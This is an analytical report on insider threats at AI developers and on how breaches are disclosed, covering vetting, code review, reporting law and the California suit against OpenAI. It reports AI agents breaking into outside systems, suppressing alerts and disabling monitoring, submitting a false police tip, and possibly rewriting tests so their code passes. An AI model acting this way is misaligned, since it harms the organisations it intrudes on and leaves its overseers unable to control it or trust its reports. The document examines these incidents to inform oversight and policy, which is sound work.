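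Anyone who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access. The security firm Hacktron AI says three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository. Narrower employee access would have reduced what the researchers could see, whether or not any employee was disloyal.

A log is tamper-evident if each entry contains a checksum of the entry before it. Altering an old entry changes its checksum, so the next entry no longer matches. To hide the change, someone would have to recompute the checksums in every later entry, and he would still fail if the company kept a recent checksum on a machine he could not reach. But somebody has to read the log. Google had records of Ding's first uploads long before anyone there looked at them.

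Behaviour monitoring software, which is meant to close that gap, compares an employee's actions with his usual behaviour or that of others in the same job. By March 2024 OpenAI was advertising for a manager to run such a system and oversee controls on data leaving the company. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team in 2025. AI models now sort almost all of the company's security alerts before a human analyst sees them, but people remain responsible for high-impact decisions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

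### Approval by a second person

The software that stores a company's code can block an engineer's change from the live version until somebody else has approved that exact text. If the engineer edits the change afterwards, the approval lapses. For safety-critical code, the company can require an approver from a short list of people who understand the relevant filter or training run.

Suppose three of a company's 6,000 employees are hostile and one of them proposes a bad change. If the system picks the approver at random from all the other employees, it has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of picking one of the other two. An engineer who picks the approver can choose an accomplice, or a colleague who approves everything without reading it. Picking at random from a short list of approvers is therefore a simple improvement, though an honest approver can still miss a well-disguised change.

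The rule also misses changes made outside the normal review process. Companies usually let a few administrators skip review in an emergency, and any use of those accounts should trigger its own alert. Prompts, training data and the settings of monitoring tools may be stored outside the code repository. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI's staff often modified the test environments for new models and that the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

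A company can apply the same principle to theft by requiring two people to authorise any copying of the weights, much as some banks require two employees to open a vault. This does not prevent spying, because a spy can listen without anyone's approval.

### When an agent writes the change

A two-person rule requires a second person to approve code, on the assumption that a person wrote it. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, and the engineer who gave it the task may be the only human who reads the result. If that engineer counts as the second person, a hostile engineer can ask an agent for a weaker filter and approve it himself. To prevent this, the company has to require approval from someone other than the person who instructed the agent.

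Reviewers can ask a human author why a line of code is there and judge the answer by what they know of the colleague. An AI agent produces a fluent explanation whether or not the explanation is correct, so reviewers need to see the instructions it received and any web pages it read, which can contain instructions planted by an attacker. They should also check whether the agent added outside software or rewrote a test so that its own code would pass.

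The practical difficulty with reviewing code is its volume. If a team's agents write 50,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer gets through 2,000, the team needs 25 full-time reviewers. If only 4% of those lines are safety-critical, one person can read all the safety-critical code and software can check the rest. This only works if the company knows which files are safety-critical, but an agent can weaken a filter by changing an ordinary file that the filter depends on.

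OpenAI uses its Codex tool to check code changes, according to Help Net Security, and uses models to look for employees and systems with excessive permissions. Automated review can keep up with automated code writing, but when the same model writes and reviews the code, a backdoor or blind spot in that model affects both tasks. Using another developer's model for review would reduce that risk but would expose the code to a competitor.

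Martin and Mercer (2025) complain in *I'm Sorry Dave* that personnel security and AI have developed without any meaningful exchange, even though organisations now give AI tools tasks that trusted people used to do. Most of the controls in the table also apply to AI agents. A developer can test an agent before giving it a job, restrict what it can reach and log what it does. Restricting access probably matters most, because an agent that works under an engineer's account can open whatever the engineer can. In OpenAI's July incident, the agents chained together weaknesses that included passwords or keys leaked online.

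### A screening example

The figures in this example are invented because no developer publishes the error rates of its vetting. A company has 6,000 staff, 3 of whom are hostile. Its vetting flags 80% of hostile staff and 2% of everyone else. On average, it flags 2.4 of the 3 hostile staff (0.8 × 3) and about 120 of the other 5,997 (0.02 × 5,997), so about 1 in 50 of the people flagged is hostile.

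Even if a check finds four spies in five, a flag alone doesn't justify dismissal. A company that dismissed everyone it flagged would lose 120 innocent people, many to competitors, and would still employ an average of 0.6 spies. A flag raises the chance that a given employee is hostile from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 50, which justifies a quick look at the person's recent downloads, or a conversation, and perhaps a temporary limit on access if either turns up something odd.

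Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He offered no evidence. Even if there were seven hostile employees, only about 1 flag in 22 would be correct.

Adding a second check with the same error rates helps a great deal under some conditions and very little under others.

| Rule | Hostile staff flagged | Innocent staff flagged | Share of flags that are right |
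|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 2.4 | 120 | 2% |
| Two independent checks, and both must flag | 1.9 | 2.4 | 44% |
| Two independent checks, and either may flag | 2.9 | 237 | 1% |
| Both must flag, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 1.9 | 60 | 3% |

The last row shows the realistic danger. If both checks screen for foreign ties, an employee whose parents live in Shanghai will fail both for the same harmless reason. Combining a background check with an unrelated check, such as a review of file access, gives results closer to the second row. Requiring both flags also means the company misses more of the hostile people, an average of 1.1 out of 3.

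Checking people more often produces more false alarms. A round of background checks every few years produces 120, but software that monitors behaviour every working day, with the same 2% error rate, would produce about 30,000 a year. The software has to be far more selective about whom it flags, so it will miss more real threats.

The Pentagon plans to use AI to check the foreign ties of academics it funds, according to Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026). The Pentagon's inspector general had found that the two overseers doing this job were too few to check the ties declared under 27,000 research awards. University representatives object that earlier AI-assisted reviews drew false conclusions about work with China, and that one by House Republicans mislabelled a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan. David Cattler, who until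 September 2025 led the agency that screens people for clearances, calls such tools extremely useful for finding patterns but wants human analysts to judge context and intent. Human review makes sense if most of the flags are wrong, provided the analysts have time to do more than confirm what the software suggests.

### The dispute over foreign nationals

Many of the people a developer would vet most closely are foreign. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article by Khawam and Schnabel, cites a finding by Georgetown's CSET that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Neither figure covers a particular company's staff, and developers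 do not publish equivalent figures.

Before anyone found a recorder at OpenAI, members of the administration had suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry resistance kept the idea out of the June executive order, according to The Information. In January, eleven senators had asked the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, as New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports. After the OpenAI arrest, Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, raised concerns about foreign nationals at AI companies. She argued that a spy could do harm without stealing a model, because a company's plans and partners are also valuable, according to Mint.

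Kremer is right about the value of such information, but the senators' case for exclusion is stronger. They point to the Chinese law on helping the intelligence services, and the state can also put pressure on relatives in China. A background check cannot rule out future pressure, so the senators regard vetting as insufficient.

Their argument is not enough to justify a ban on foreign employees. Suppose half of the company's 6,000 employees are foreign and, to make the best case for a ban, that all three hostile employees are among them. The company would have to remove 3,000 people to exclude those three, and a foreign service could then look for an American with debts to recruit. Ahmad Abouammo, the Twitter employee convicted of acting for Saudi Arabia, was a US citizen. A nationality rule would also miss naturalised Americans whose relatives in China could be pressured. Narrow access and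 a second approval requirement limit what an employee under pressure can do, regardless of nationality.

Exclusion may also drive people to hostile countries. The Federation of American Scientists argues that researchers who lose federal grants on security grounds keep their ideas and have a reason to seek money elsewhere, and that a rare unscrupulous one might approach a hostile government. The same applies to dismissed AI engineers, and China actively recruits through programmes such as Qiming.

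Prosecutors have overreached before. Military Times reports that under the China Initiative, in Trump's first term, they charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* notes that the 2024 report on screening at Google and OpenAI had already raised worries about growing xenophobia in an industry with many workers of Asian descent. A system that produces 120 false alarms for every two or three true ones will add to these worries if most of the people it flags come from one country.

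### What the law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject or dismiss people because of their national origin. It exempts jobs with security requirements set under a statute or executive order, but most jobs at an AI developer have none. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids much discrimination by citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. This act protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. They can still complain under Title VII if the real reason they were rejected or dismissed was their national origin.

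The deemed-export rule, which Anthropic encountered in June, can require a company to treat some foreign staff differently. It treats permanent residents like citizens, so it would not have restricted Alfozan at OpenAI. Companies can also go too far in applying it. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents for export checks.

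A model's answers may need a licence even when the model itself does not. Khawam and Schnabel point out that an employee who tests an unreleased model on chemical weapons could receive controlled information by running the test. Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Nationals of some partner countries qualify for exceptions, but Chinese nationals do not. The arms export rules set a policy of refusing licences to share technical data on weapons with Chinese nationals, so a developer may have to exclude them from certain tests entirely.

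### Vetting according to access

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, and Schnabel want developers to write technology control plans, as defence contractors and chip makers have done for decades. These plans set out who may see what information and how the company screens, trains and supervises those people. Contractors record who opened a stored file, but a model can generate controlled information on request, so the main adaptation is that developers should record the questions and answers.

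The amount of vetting would depend on the harm an employee could do. Most staff would need only to have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models, or test them for hacking and weapons knowledge, would be asked about "substantive contacts". This term from the arms export rules covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business ties there. The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would get something close to a security clearance review, which would cover their finances and be repeated.

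The screening example supports this approach. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 employees are in the top group, including one of the three hostile people. The same check would have an 80% chance of flagging him and would also flag about 1.2 innocent colleagues on average, so about 40% of flags would be correct. The company could investigate each one properly.

Questions about contacts will still mostly affect foreign staff, since a Chinese engineer who visits her parents every year would meet any definition of regular travel to China. Asking about foreign contacts also won't identify an American with a grudge, who could weaken a filter just as easily. Khawam and Schnabel focus on foreign employees because export law does. A developer would do better to put everyone in at least the top group through the same review, which also makes a discrimination claim harder to bring.

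State law complicates the deeper checks. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where an employer that buys an investigative report on a candidate must tell the candidate, get written consent and offer a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that a counter-intelligence assessment should not be shared with the candidate. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state procedures for a few defined jobs.

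Keeping the recommendations secret would protect the agencies' sources, but a wrongly flagged employee could not point out that the agency had confused him with somebody else. In the 6,000-person example, nearly every flagged employee is innocent. If the government does advise on access, it needs a way to hear objections, such as a reviewer with a clearance who can question the employee without revealing the source.

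The deadline in the White House memorandum has passed with no public sign that government help with vetting has begun, though agencies could be helping quietly. The NSA gives three aims for its AI Security Center, now renamed after "super intelligence": countering vulnerabilities, building partnerships and promoting good practice. Vetting is not among them. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* describes the tasks that Jay Clayton's task force took up at its first meeting, and vetting is not one of those either, although Clayton cited the OpenAI case the next day as evidence of how far people will go.

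### Outside assessors

Developers are meanwhile giving outsiders access to sensitive material. After signing the White House accord, OpenAI named four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its safety work. Depending on the task, they will see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will test whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.

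This is much better access than most auditors have had, and the experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that it helps auditors find a hidden objective. Outsiders may also notice tampering that an executive has ordered, because they do not depend on him for promotion. However, their organisations do depend on OpenAI for continued access.

Every assessor is also a new insider. If the four organisations sent 40 people, and 1 in 2,000 of them were hostile as in the screening example, they would add an expected 0.02 hostile insiders to the company's 3. But those 40 would see more than most employees do, and a foreign service that found OpenAI hard to infiltrate might try a small research group instead. Outside testers can also cause harm by accident. ITPro reports that misconfigurations at Irregular, a security testing firm, led to some of the incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and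 Anthropic.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, held three workshops with 39 experts and found no standard way of granting, monitoring or withdrawing an AI safety evaluator's access. People who have finished their work may therefore keep it indefinitely, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. RUSI wants common rules for all three steps, and a shared vocabulary so that developers, evaluators and governments mean the same thing by "access".

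A developer can fix the worst access problems without waiting for a standard by giving assessors accounts that expire on a set date and having them work on the developer's machines, where they can read code and run checkpoints but not copy either. Vetting is harder because the assessors' employer hires them and may be too small to run its own checks. If the developer did the vetting itself, it could exclude assessors who ask awkward questions, so a third party would be a better choice.

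## How breaches stay secret, and who must be told

Vetting, access limits and code review will sometimes fail, and a few people inside the company are usually the first to learn of the breach. They then decide whether to tell anyone else, and that decision depends largely on whether the company was the victim of the breach or its source.

A breach of a developer happens when someone gets into the company's systems, or misuses existing access, and copies or changes something. A breach by an AI system happens when the company's own model gets into someone else's computers. Outsiders may have no way to notice that a spy has copied a developer's weights, but a model that breaks into a hospital leaves traces in the hospital's logs, so its developer can't be sure of keeping the breach secret. This probably helps explain why nearly all the breaches that AI companies disclosed in 2026 were by their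 models, and it means the disclosures don't show that theft is rarer.

Some incidents fall into both categories. California alleges that some of OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. An agent with that access might be able to reach whatever a human intruder would want, though press accounts of the allegation don't mention any theft of model weights.

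### From discovery to publication

A company can disclose only the breaches it notices, and it partly controls how much it notices. METR, a non-profit that tests models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

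Anthropic found most of its later cases by rereading old transcripts. It began in July with tests where it had asked a model to attack something, then widened the search to any test where Claude could have reached the internet. A company that keeps poor records, or never rereads them, would have found no such cases to report.

When staff notice something odd, they have to judge whether it matters. Early facts are often wrong and false alarms waste people's time, so some checking is reasonable. But the people checking may own shares in the company or have a launch coming up. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that executives told the staff and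 the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The FBI could have checked for such ties much better than OpenAI could.

The victim needs to know soonest, because it can change passwords, fix the vulnerability and look for other damage. If a government agency keeps its access logs for 90 days and hears of an intrusion after 84, it has six days to save the evidence. A developer may need time to work out whose system its model entered, since a transcript can show an address but not who owns it. The developer may also delay telling the victim because the victim could sue or call a reporter.

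A company has fewer good reasons to keep a serious breach from the government, which can look for other victims and can keep a secret. But what the company tells one agency may reach another that wants to sue it. Sometimes the government itself wants a breach kept secret, for example when investigators are watching an intruder who doesn't know he has been detected.

Publication can also expose victims to further attacks. Anthropic's October report on its models' behaviour did not name the outside organisations. The company said some of them had asked for this, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, a Bloomberg report. 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, relaying the Washington Post, gives another reason, that the names could point attackers to weak websites. Both are sound reasons to withhold the names until the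 owners have repaired their sites, but they don't explain why Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents, which would help no attacker. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, called the disclosures insufficient and wanted a deeper investigation of the causes.

### How long disclosure took

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
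| A hacker reads OpenAI's internal messages | Early 2023 | July 2024, from the press | About 15 months after OpenAI told its staff |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026, from Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Incident involving a Google model | May 2026 | September 2026, when Google confirmed it | Three to five months |
| An OpenAI model enters Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 10 September 2026, when OpenAI told the government | 84 days |
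| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 10 days from the start to OpenAI's announcement |
| Claude sends Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 7 October 2026, when Anthropic told the police | 81 days |
| Claude submits 20 US visa applications | Disputed | 8 October 2026, when Anthropic told the State Department | At least five weeks, perhaps over a year |

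Only the first row describes a breach of a developer. It also has the longest delay of the rows with firm dates, and that delay ended because somebody talked to a newspaper.

OpenAI was quickest to disclose the attack on Hugging Face, which had already noticed and announced it. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face went public, that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced this the next day. Where no victim complained, the companies took months to disclose incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI firms disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers had discovered them.

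The Philadelphia case has the most complete dates. During a test, a small Claude model found a website collecting information about an unsolved murder. It submitted the form with a claim that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. A spam filter caught the message before any detective saw it. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet PJ Media, reports that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic took 72 days to find the mistake and nine more to report it. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the total from 81 days to 75, so better detection could have saved far more time than a stricter deadline.

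Accounts of the visa applications conflict. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026. If PJ Media is right, most of them went unreported for more than thirteen months. If MeriTalk is right, those from August 2026 went unreported for between five and ten weeks. All 20 were incomplete, so the State Department processed none of them, and the model did not hack the department's systems. Anthropic tests models on practice websites and real ones. In one case it described, a model that could not use a dummy government form found the real one and submitted it.

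These two cases did little damage, but they show that the early stages of a breach can look ordinary, since a model filling in a form looks much the same in a log as a model doing its job. Anthropic's three earlier break-ins were more serious. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

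### California's suit and the eighty incidents

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Reuters, he was the first state official to sue the company over the cyberattacks. In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint includes a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a claim for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a large number of people.

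Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint alleges that OpenAI itself told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to KPBS, that is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

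Without a list, we can't tell how serious the 80 incidents were. "Lost control" could describe hundreds of agents attacking a company for two and a half days, or one agent opening a website it should have left alone. Anthropic's October cases show that a thorough search finds many small incidents, so a company that counts everything will look worse than one that counts only break-ins. The complaint does describe some incidents, including access to software repositories, websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

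The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages about selected incidents. It allegedly withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, while International Business Times UK dates it to October. Either way, OpenAI had at most eleven weeks to answer before the state sued. That is a short time to produce a large set of technical records, but enough to list any incidents it had already counted.

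OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical reports and independent reviews the company has published since July. Anthropic and Meta have indeed reported similar break-ins, but that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI disclosed fewer incidents to the public than to the state.

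The suit asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state could try to count more violations, for instance by counting each misleading statement separately. It also asks the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. No court has ruled on any of this. Other states are also putting pressure on OpenAI. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced a coalition of 15 states that wants the company to account for the Hugging Face breach.

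Bonta did not bring a separate claim for breaking California's AI incident-reporting law, even though it was in force during all the summer's incidents. The law's terms may explain why.

### What the reporting rules require

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An anonymous yearly summary, from 2027 |
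| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Nearly the same incidents | 72 hours after the company knows or reasonably believes that one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | General reporting by that office |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents, among them serious cyber breaches and the copying of weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Normally nothing from the report itself |
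| US securities rules, Form 8-K | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does | The SEC | The filing |
| The federal scheme Jay Clayton is considering | Undecided; so far, "incidents" involving a company's models | "Immediately", with no number of days | The government and the affected parties | Undecided |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California can fine the largest developers up to $1 million per violation. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has filed one. The state's emergency office may pass the reports to the federal government. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027. If it covers only a few incidents, readers may be able to guess which companies were involved, because so few build models this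 large.

The EU code gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, rights or the environment. The developer must then send updates and a final report. The code is voluntary, but it spells out how a company can meet its binding duty under the AI Act to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused.

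The SEC rule is the only one in the table that reliably leads to publication. It is meant to inform investors and covers companies with publicly traded shares, such as Google's parent Alphabet. A company must describe the nature, scope and timing of an incident and its likely effect on the business, but not technical details that would hinder the repair. The company decides whether an incident is "material", which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A firm as large as Alphabet could argue that the theft of one model is not material. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded in 2023, so the rule would not have required it to disclose the breach of its messaging system.

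The attorney general can delay a filing by notifying the SEC in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30 and, in extraordinary national security cases, a further 60, for a total of 120 days. On 19 April 2024, AT&T learned that a hacker claimed to have copied its customers' call records. The Justice Department twice approved a delay, and AT&T told the public in a filing on 12 July, 84 days after learning of the claim. Australia waited just as long to hear about its Medicare portal, but in AT&T's case the company and the FBI were working on the breach in the meantime.

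The federal scheme still consists mostly of a demand. On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosures, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force said that for AI companies "this notification and remediation process is not optional". They also wanted Anthropic to be fully open with the public and to make amends to the people affected. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, which relays Axios, says the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. Eight days later, Clayton said in an interview that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk reports that his task force is considering mandatory reporting and wants a process for companies and agencies to identify harms and coordinate their responses.

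A duty to report breaches would need a legal basis. Congress could pass a law, or the president could try using the Defense Production Act, as Biden did for his reporting rule. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equally strict federal standard instead of its own, so a federal scheme might spare companies some duplicate paperwork.

### A theft that injures nobody

SB 53 does not require a developer to report a theft of weights that injures nobody. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers only four situations:

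- Somebody accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

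Suppose a foreign spy copies all of the imagined company's terabyte of weights in March, and the company finds out in April. No reporting deadline starts, because nobody has been harmed. If a hacking group uses the stolen model to shut down a hospital the following January and a patient dies, the company must report the theft if it learns of the connection. By then, about nine months have passed since the company discovered the theft, and it is too late for the state to warn the hospital. The 24-hour rule wouldn't require an earlier report, because it too applies only to critical safety incidents.

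Other parts of the law come close to requiring companies to disclose a theft. The largest developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that praised its own security after a theft might break that rule, but it could comply by saying nothing. The injury requirement does mean that companies don't have to report every suspicious login to the state. A threshold based on how much was copied, or on whether the copy would run, would have done the same while still covering the theft of a complete model.

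New York came closer to closing this gap. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 covered any theft of model weights that was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even if no one had been harmed yet. Amendments in 2026 replaced most of that text with wording close to California's.

The EU code lists the copying of model weights, including by the model itself, among the breaches to report within five days. A company could object that copying alone is not a serious incident, because the AI Act defines one by harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights, but it would then have to explain why the code mentions weights at all. A developer that sells in Europe is safer assuming the five-day limit applies. The stolen model might also threaten American hospitals and banks, and Americans would depend on the EU to tell the US government.

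### The Medicare case under each rule

An OpenAI model entered the Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. The date OpenAI discovered the intrusion is not public, and most of the deadlines depend on it. For illustration, the table assumes that staff discovered the intrusion on Monday 3 August and immediately saw how serious it was.

| Rule | Does it cover the case? | Report due if it applied |
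|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not. There is no reported injury. It would apply if the model had deceived OpenAI's monitors in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. | 18 August |
| RAISE Act | No. It was not yet in force, and its list of incidents has the same limits. | 6 August |
| EU code | Possibly, as a serious cyber breach | 8 August |
| SEC rule | No. It covers threats to a company's own systems and data, and these belonged to Australia. | 7 August |
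| Super Intelligence Force | Yes, on the wording of its demand, but it made the demand 29 days after OpenAI told Australia. | "Immediately" |

On the assumed date, OpenAI would have been 33 days late under the EU code, if the code applied. Its lawyers could argue that it did not, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that has entered a real government portal is arguably in such conditions, whatever its developer intended. It is also unclear whether European officials would expect to be told about harm in Australia.

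So an 84-day delay may have broken none of these rules. Even a punctual report under the four written ones would have gone to Sacramento, New York, Brussels or investors, and none of the four requires a developer to tell the organisation its model broke into. Only the Super Intelligence Force demands this, and it has no enforcement powers of its own.

Australia's privacy law puts the main duty on whoever holds the data. An organisation that suspects a serious data breach has 30 days to assess it, and must notify the regulator and the people affected if serious harm is likely. The agency behind the portal could not start that assessment until it had reason to suspect a breach. Its 30 days would have ended on 10 October, 114 days after the intrusion.

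SB 53 may fit another of OpenAI's disclosures better. If agents inside the company suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, that could count as the fourth kind of incident, depending on whether they deceived OpenAI and how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI judges this before anyone else can. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. OpenAI had set up that test to measure hacking, which is a different skill from deceiving the developer, so the exception for deliberate tests might not apply.

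### Confidential reports or publication

Companies are more likely to report early if the report stays confidential. American aviation has relied on confidential reporting since 1976. Pilots send accounts of their mistakes to NASA rather than to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes the names and publishes what happened so that other pilots can learn from it. The regulator generally waives penalties, including licence suspension, for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

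The arrangement would be harder to copy for AI. Removing a pilot's name hides him among hundreds of thousands of others, but removing a company's name would offer less protection, because only a handful of companies could have built a swarm of agents able to break into Hugging Face. NASA is also a neutral recipient, while Clayton coordinates agencies that buy AI models and may want to use the flaws those models find. A developer that reported a new flaw to his task force would therefore want a promise that the software's maker would hear about it too.

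The California suit gives companies a reason to be wary of disclosure in any form. The state drew on OpenAI's own public reports, and the most damaging number in its case came from the company. Other developers will have noticed that the firm with the most published incidents was also the first one a state sued over such incidents. Bonta would presumably answer that he sued over inadequate safeguards and misleading statements, which confidentiality shouldn't excuse. To address both concerns, a law could bar the use of a company's promptly filed report as evidence in a civil case while leaving the state free to prove the same facts from other records.

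Publicity has produced some of the quickest disclosures. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July followed Hugging Face's, and Anthropic published its October report hours after Philadelphia's police criticised the company for late notice. On 16 September, after two months of press coverage, OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If Hugging Face had been able to complain only to a confidential office, OpenAI would have been under less pressure to explain itself.

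Outsiders can also check a published account. The White House knows what Anthropic told it about the visa applications, but reporters have not been able to establish even the year. If an agency wrongly decided that an incident was harmless, independent researchers could correct the mistake only if they had heard of the incident. OpenAI has hired four groups to assess its safety work, and ITPro reports that public findings will follow. That may help a little, but the groups are assessing how models behave, not whether a spy has stolen one.

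For a breach by a model, the two methods can be used in sequence. The victim hears within days, a government office gets a confidential report at the same time, and the public gets an account once the victim has repaired its system or a fixed period has passed. Software researchers already work this way. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If OpenAI had told Australia on the assumed date of 3 August, a 90-day limit would have required a public account by 1 November.

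The case for secrecy is stronger when weights are stolen, because the thief may not know that anyone has noticed. If the FBI is watching a foreign group's servers, an announcement could end the surveillance before investigators learn who else has a copy. But a stolen model stays dangerous for months, and the hospitals and banks that could be attacked with it need to prepare. The government could warn them, without naming the developer, that a hostile group has a model of a certain strength. It can do so only if the developer has reported the theft, which no general rule in the United States yet requires.

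## Who checks the agencies, and what staff may reveal

The government can hide how well it examines companies' models, just as companies can hide breaches from the government. Judging whether the NSA's review works would require knowing which models the agency tested, how it scored them and what they did after release. Suppose the NSA tests 20 models in a year and clears 15, and criminals later use two models to attack hospitals. The public would hear about the attacks, but not whether the NSA had misjudged those models or never tested them. The agency would need a better test in the first case and would need to test more models in the second.

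### What each overseer can see

| Overseer | What it can see of the review | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
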